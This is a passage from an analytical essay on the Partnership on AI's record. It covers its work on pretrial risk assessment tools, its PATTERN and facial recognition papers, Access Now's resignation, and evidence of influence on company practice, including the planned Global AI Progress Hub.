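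California planned to rely heavily on pretrial algorithms. Senate Bill 10, which the governor signed in August 2018, was due to abolish cash bail in October 2019 and require courts to assess everyone arrested for a felony and some people arrested for lesser offences. The Judicial Council of California's *Criminal Procedure* (2018) explains that, with some exceptions, pretrial staff would have to release people assessed as low risk and could release or hold those at medium risk. They would have to hold anyone at high risk until arraignment, when a judge would decide on release. The council, which was writing the rules for applying the law, proposed that courts give the scores "significant weight" and asked for comments by 14 December.

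Rodrigo Ochigame was then a graduate researcher on AI ethics at the MIT Media Lab, a PAI partner. PAI's staff asked academic members that November to contribute to a joint statement to the council, according to Ochigame's article *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (The Intercept, 2019). The staff saw "room to impact this legislation". That is hard to reconcile with the founders' statement that PAI did not intend to lobby, although the bill was already law by then.

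Ochigame and three colleagues objected to the draft in December. Their research had led them to oppose the tools altogether, partly because arrest and conviction records are a poor guide to how people behave. PAI's draft focused on minimum requirements for using the tools responsibly, such as training users and checking for biased data. One colleague wrote that this approach would validate the tools by treating the issue as a technical problem that better data could solve. Another wrote that "Neither ACLU nor MIT nor any non-profit has any power in PAI".

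PAI's staff responded in the final version by noting that many experts thought it unjust to detain anyone on a risk score alone, without an individual hearing. That view conflicted with Senate Bill 10, which required high-risk people to be held before any hearing, so the note was more than the "meek concession" Ochigame called it. The conflict was less serious if the hearing followed quickly. PAI later wrote that the hearing had to be timely, and that many US jurisdictions limit detention without a hearing to 24 or 48 hours.

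The four researchers urged Joichi Ito, the lab's director, to withdraw the lab from PAI. Ochigame wanted the lab to make a public statement and form a "counter alliance" with other academic and nonprofit groups. Ito had some sympathy, and complained to a hedge fund manager that "they water down stuff we try to say" about pretrial scores. But the lab stayed, which Ochigame attributes to its convenient ties with industry. PAI still listed the lab as a Partner in 2025.

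Ochigame writes as a participant and a critic. Ochigame had volunteered with Critical Resistance, one of the groups campaigning against the tools, and left Ito's group when Ito's financial ties to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein became public. The emails quoted in the essay are better evidence than its account of people's motives. They show that Ito and several academics thought PAI was weakening their message, but none shows a company asking for a weaker text. PAI's staff may have chosen a moderate position because the members disagreed.

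Other Partners sent the council their own comments. Human Rights Watch (2018) argued that the proposed rules had no meaningful safeguards against abuse of the tools, and EFF urged the council to restrict their use. Both groups were evidently free to take a tougher line in their own names while belonging to PAI.

### What PAI opposed in 2019 and 2020

PAI expanded its work on California into a national report, which it published on 26 April 2019. PAI's press release, *Artificial Intelligence Research and Ethics Community Calls for Standards in Criminal Justice* (2019), contains almost the same sentence about individual hearings that Ochigame quotes from the final statement, and the same list of topics. PAI's position therefore probably changed little between the two texts.

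In its *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System*, PAI opposed detaining people or keeping them detained on the basis of these tools alone. It advised policymakers either to avoid the tools in decisions to incarcerate or to find ways to meet ten requirements, and it did not believe any existing tool met them all.

The first requirement is that the training data measure what the tool is supposed to predict. A tool meant to predict whether someone will commit a crime usually predicts arrest instead, because nobody has complete records of who commits crimes. But police arrest some groups more often than others for the same behaviour. Black Americans, for instance, are much more likely than white Americans to be arrested for possessing marijuana, although the two groups use it at similar rates. PAI thought fixing this would take major new data collection.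 Other requirements include estimates of uncertainty, public access to the tool's design and data, and regular independent audits.

PAI wrote that it might be reasonable to use the tools to release more people automatically. Its members disagreed about whether a better tool could ever justify detaining someone without an individual hearing. Peter Eckersley, who helped convene the experts at PAI, wrote that they had reached consensus on the requirements but not on whether such systems would ever be appropriate.

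Both supporters and critics of the tools could accept this. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a PAI Partner, said that no US jurisdiction was close to meeting the requirements. Arnold Ventures, which promoted a tool called the Public Safety Assessment, agreed with the report's principles in its *Statement of Support for Partnership on AI’s Risk Assessment Recommendations* (2019). It evidently did not see the report as a reason to withdraw the tool.

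Ito, Ochigame and sixteen others went further two months later, in a letter they sent in a personal capacity to an Illinois court commission. *Technical Flaws of Pretrial Risk Assessments Raise Grave Concerns* (Barabas, Benjamin, Bowers and colleagues, 2019) cited the data used to build the Public Safety Assessment. Of the people the tool flagged for violence, 8% were arrested for a violent crime before trial, compared with 2% of those it did not flag. A judge who jailed everyone with a flag would therefore detain twelve or thirteen people for each one who would have been arrested for violence. The signatories concluded that technical fixes could not solve the tools' problems and recommended other reforms. PAI had left open whether better tools might work, although it said that policymakers should compare the tools with other reforms wherever possible.

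PAI's 2020 paper, *Why PATTERN Should Not Be Used* (Fogliato, Xiang and Chouldechova), opposed a single use of PATTERN, a tool that estimates the risk that a federal prisoner will reoffend. In March 2020, Attorney General William Barr had made the PATTERN score a factor in deciding which prisoners to move to home confinement during the COVID-19 pandemic, and anyone who scored above the minimum level of risk lost priority.

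They objected that nobody had designed or tested PATTERN for home confinement or for a pandemic. Its general score treated the risk of rearrest, largely for low-level crimes, as a danger to the public, and did not account for illnesses that made COVID-19 more dangerous. According to the Partnership on AI's *Taking a Stand Against AI Misuse*, an earlier version gave the minimum score to 7% of African American men and 30% of white men.

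The paper did not oppose using PATTERN as intended, to guide programmes that reduce reoffending. Partnership on AI presented the paper as the work of its researchers, not as the view of any member. The paper's position was common. More than 150 organisations asked Barr to withdraw the guidance, according to Koepke in *Why PATTERN shouldn't determine "priority release" during COVID*.

### Facial recognition and Access Now's resignation

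PAI held workshops on facial recognition from September 2019 to January 2020 and published the resulting paper, *Understanding Facial Recognition Systems*, in February 2020. The paper distinguishes verification, which checks a face against one known person, from identification, which searches a database for possible matches. It explains that accepting weaker matches in a search makes the system less likely to miss someone but more likely to pick out the wrong person. It also lists questions for policymakers to ask. PAI said recommendations on the technology's use were outside the paper's scope.

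Access Now had joined PAI in 2019. In announcing this, it said it hoped to help create and enforce ways of holding organisations accountable for harming human rights, and warned that ethical principles were not enough without binding safeguards. It welcomed the facial recognition paper as an important contribution, according to Partnership on AI's *Industry and Civil Society Organizations Demystify Facial Recognition Systems* (2020), but called for "red lines" where nobody should develop or use the technology. Eight months later, on 13 October 2020, Access Now announced its resignation.

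Access Now said in its letter that civil society had an increasingly small role in PAI. It had not seen PAI change member companies' attitudes or get them to consult civil society systematically. It also wrote that members' views differed so radically that PAI's publications could not match Access Now's positions, which included support for a ban on facial recognition that enables mass surveillance.

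Almost any organisation that included both the technology's sellers and its opponents would have disagreed over a ban. The other two complaints are more damaging, because PAI exists to give civil society a role and to improve what companies do. But those complaints are hard to check, because Access Now gave no examples in the letter.

Lyons replied for PAI on the technology news site VentureBeat (2020), saying that changing industry practice takes a long time and that PAI had been running programmes for only two years. Lyons said companies had already made some "incremental choices" because of their involvement, such as Facebook and Microsoft taking part in a contest to detect deepfakes. Lyons also mentioned PAI's work on fairness and transparency but would not name the companies involved. On facial recognition, Lyons said PAI assesses each topic separately to see where it can have the most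 impact, and is not always in the best position to take a stance.

The ACLU also campaigned for bans on facial recognition but has remained a Partner, so an organization can want a ban and still find PAI worth joining. Access Now continued its campaign outside PAI, and in 2021 it joined Amnesty International (2021), Human Rights Watch and many other groups in an open letter calling for a ban on facial recognition that enables mass surveillance or discriminatory targeting.

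### Were PAI's concessions cheap?

Ochigame argues that PAI could easily make concessions on pretrial tools because none of its major companies sold them. Microsoft, Google, Facebook, IBM and Amazon all had a stake in the much larger market for facial recognition. Ochigame published this argument two months before PAI released its facial recognition paper, which made no recommendations, so the argument was not devised to explain that paper.

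Lyons's explanation does not explain the difference well. If PAI chooses topics by where it can have the most effect, facial recognition looks like the better choice, because Amazon and Microsoft, two of the best-known sellers, were founding companies. PAI had no such direct connection to the courts that used pretrial scores. Alice Xiang, a researcher at PAI, told VentureBeat in 2019 that PAI had started with criminal justice because the decisions affect people's liberty and because government decisions need public debate. Those are good reasons, but they also apply to police use of facial recognition.

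Lyons may have meant that PAI had little to add to a public fight over bans, while a neutral explanation could help everyone involved. A comment by Anna Bacciarelli of Amnesty lends this some support. She said that PAI's meetings had been "critical" in developing Amnesty's analysis of the technology. But PAI could have published both an explanation and recommendations, as it had for pretrial tools.

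A better defence is that consensus was hard to reach. But the 30 to 40 Partners who contributed to the pretrial report had agreed on minimum requirements even though they disagreed about whether such tools were ever acceptable. PAI could have tried the same for police use of facial recognition. It might well have failed, since Access Now rejected "risk-based" approaches and wanted some uses banned outright.

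The need for consensus can also let industry dominate. If PAI waits for broad agreement before it makes a recommendation, a company can block one by disagreeing, without using its board seat or threatening to stop its donations. Civil society groups can do the same, but the lack of a recommendation usually favors the company selling the product.

The commercial explanation is less convincing after June 2020, when IBM stopped offering general-purpose facial recognition and Amazon and Microsoft temporarily stopped selling it to US police. Isedua Oribhabor of Access Now attributes Amazon's decision to years of pressure from civil society, investors and other campaigners in *Amazon halts police use of Rekognition*, published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. By October, a recommendation to suspend police sales would have cost these companies little in the short term, but PAI still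 took no position. The companies might have resisted such a recommendation anyway, because it would have made sales harder to resume.

Two cases are too few to separate the effect of commercial interests from that of the other differences between them. In the pretrial case, a new law and a deadline for comments gave PAI a reason to act, and its experts overwhelmingly agreed that the tools were not ready. On facial recognition, its members disagreed widely. PAI acted as one would expect if it avoided recommendations that could hurt its largest corporate members, but there is no direct evidence that a company blocked one. A draft recommendation on facial recognition that PAI dropped after a company objected would be much stronger evidence of such avoidance. A recommendation that a founding company stop selling a profitable product would be strong evidence against it.

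### Has PAI changed what companies do?

Access Now's complaint that PAI had not changed companies is easier to test, because PAI has since pointed to several examples of companies changing. The best is from 2022, when PAI says Google DeepMind adopted its recommendations on data enrichment, the work of labelling and checking data for AI systems. Companies often contract this work out to low-paid workers. In this case, a founding company accepted advice about its own operations, possibly at some cost to itself.

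Adopting a recommendation does not show that workers got better pay or conditions, or that DeepMind would have acted differently without PAI. Records of pay and contract terms from before and after 2022 would help answer the first question, and records of DeepMind's internal discussions would help answer the second.

Meta cited PAI's publication norms for responsible AI research when it released the language model OPT-175B in 2022. This shows that people at Meta knew the norms and wanted to be associated with them, but it is weaker evidence because a company can also cite guidance to support a decision it has already made.

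Eighteen supporters of the Synthetic Media Framework, PAI's guidance on AI-generated media, submitted case studies of how they had used it. These should be more informative than a citation because they describe particular decisions. But the organisations had an incentive to choose examples that made them look good, and companies that ignored the framework had no reason to take part. PAI's analysis may help others apply the framework, but checking the case studies would require outside evidence.

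PAI says that conversations among its members at a 2019 meeting inspired the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which develops a technical standard for recording where images and videos come from. If so, informal contact at PAI may have mattered more than many of its publications, though the coalition might have formed anyway.

The DeepMind example is a partial answer to Access Now, although it came two years after the resignation. None of these examples involved a company giving up a product or a market, which is what Access Now wanted on facial recognition.

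### Could the Progress Hub provide better evidence?

In July 2026, the Partnership on AI announced the Global AI Progress Hub and the *Measures of Progress* report during a United Nations meeting on AI governance. Finlay said the field had plenty of principles but lacked "proof". The Partnership plans to open the Hub to the public in spring 2027.

Organisations will record their actions, progress and outcomes separately, so an entry on data enrichment, for example, could distinguish between adopting a policy and raising workers' pay. Because the report will be annual, readers should also be able to see whether an organisation's results improve or whether it just announces new actions each year.

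The main weakness is that organisations supply their own entries and can leave out their failures. Partners are also helping to fund the work. PAI calls the report an independent assessment but does not specify in the announcement who will check the entries or whether the checkers will see internal documents. The two early contributions PAI names there come from BBC StoryWorks and the think tank New America, so they reveal little about how much AI developers will disclose.

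The evidence would be much better if companies had to set measurable targets in advance and let outside auditors check the results. The report could also compare these companies with similar ones that had not adopted PAI's guidance, to see whether the guidance made a difference.

Even a well-audited Hub would miss cases like facial recognition, where PAI made no recommendation for companies to follow. PAI could cover those cases by publishing a list of the recommendations it considered and dropped, with its reasons and any objections from Partners.
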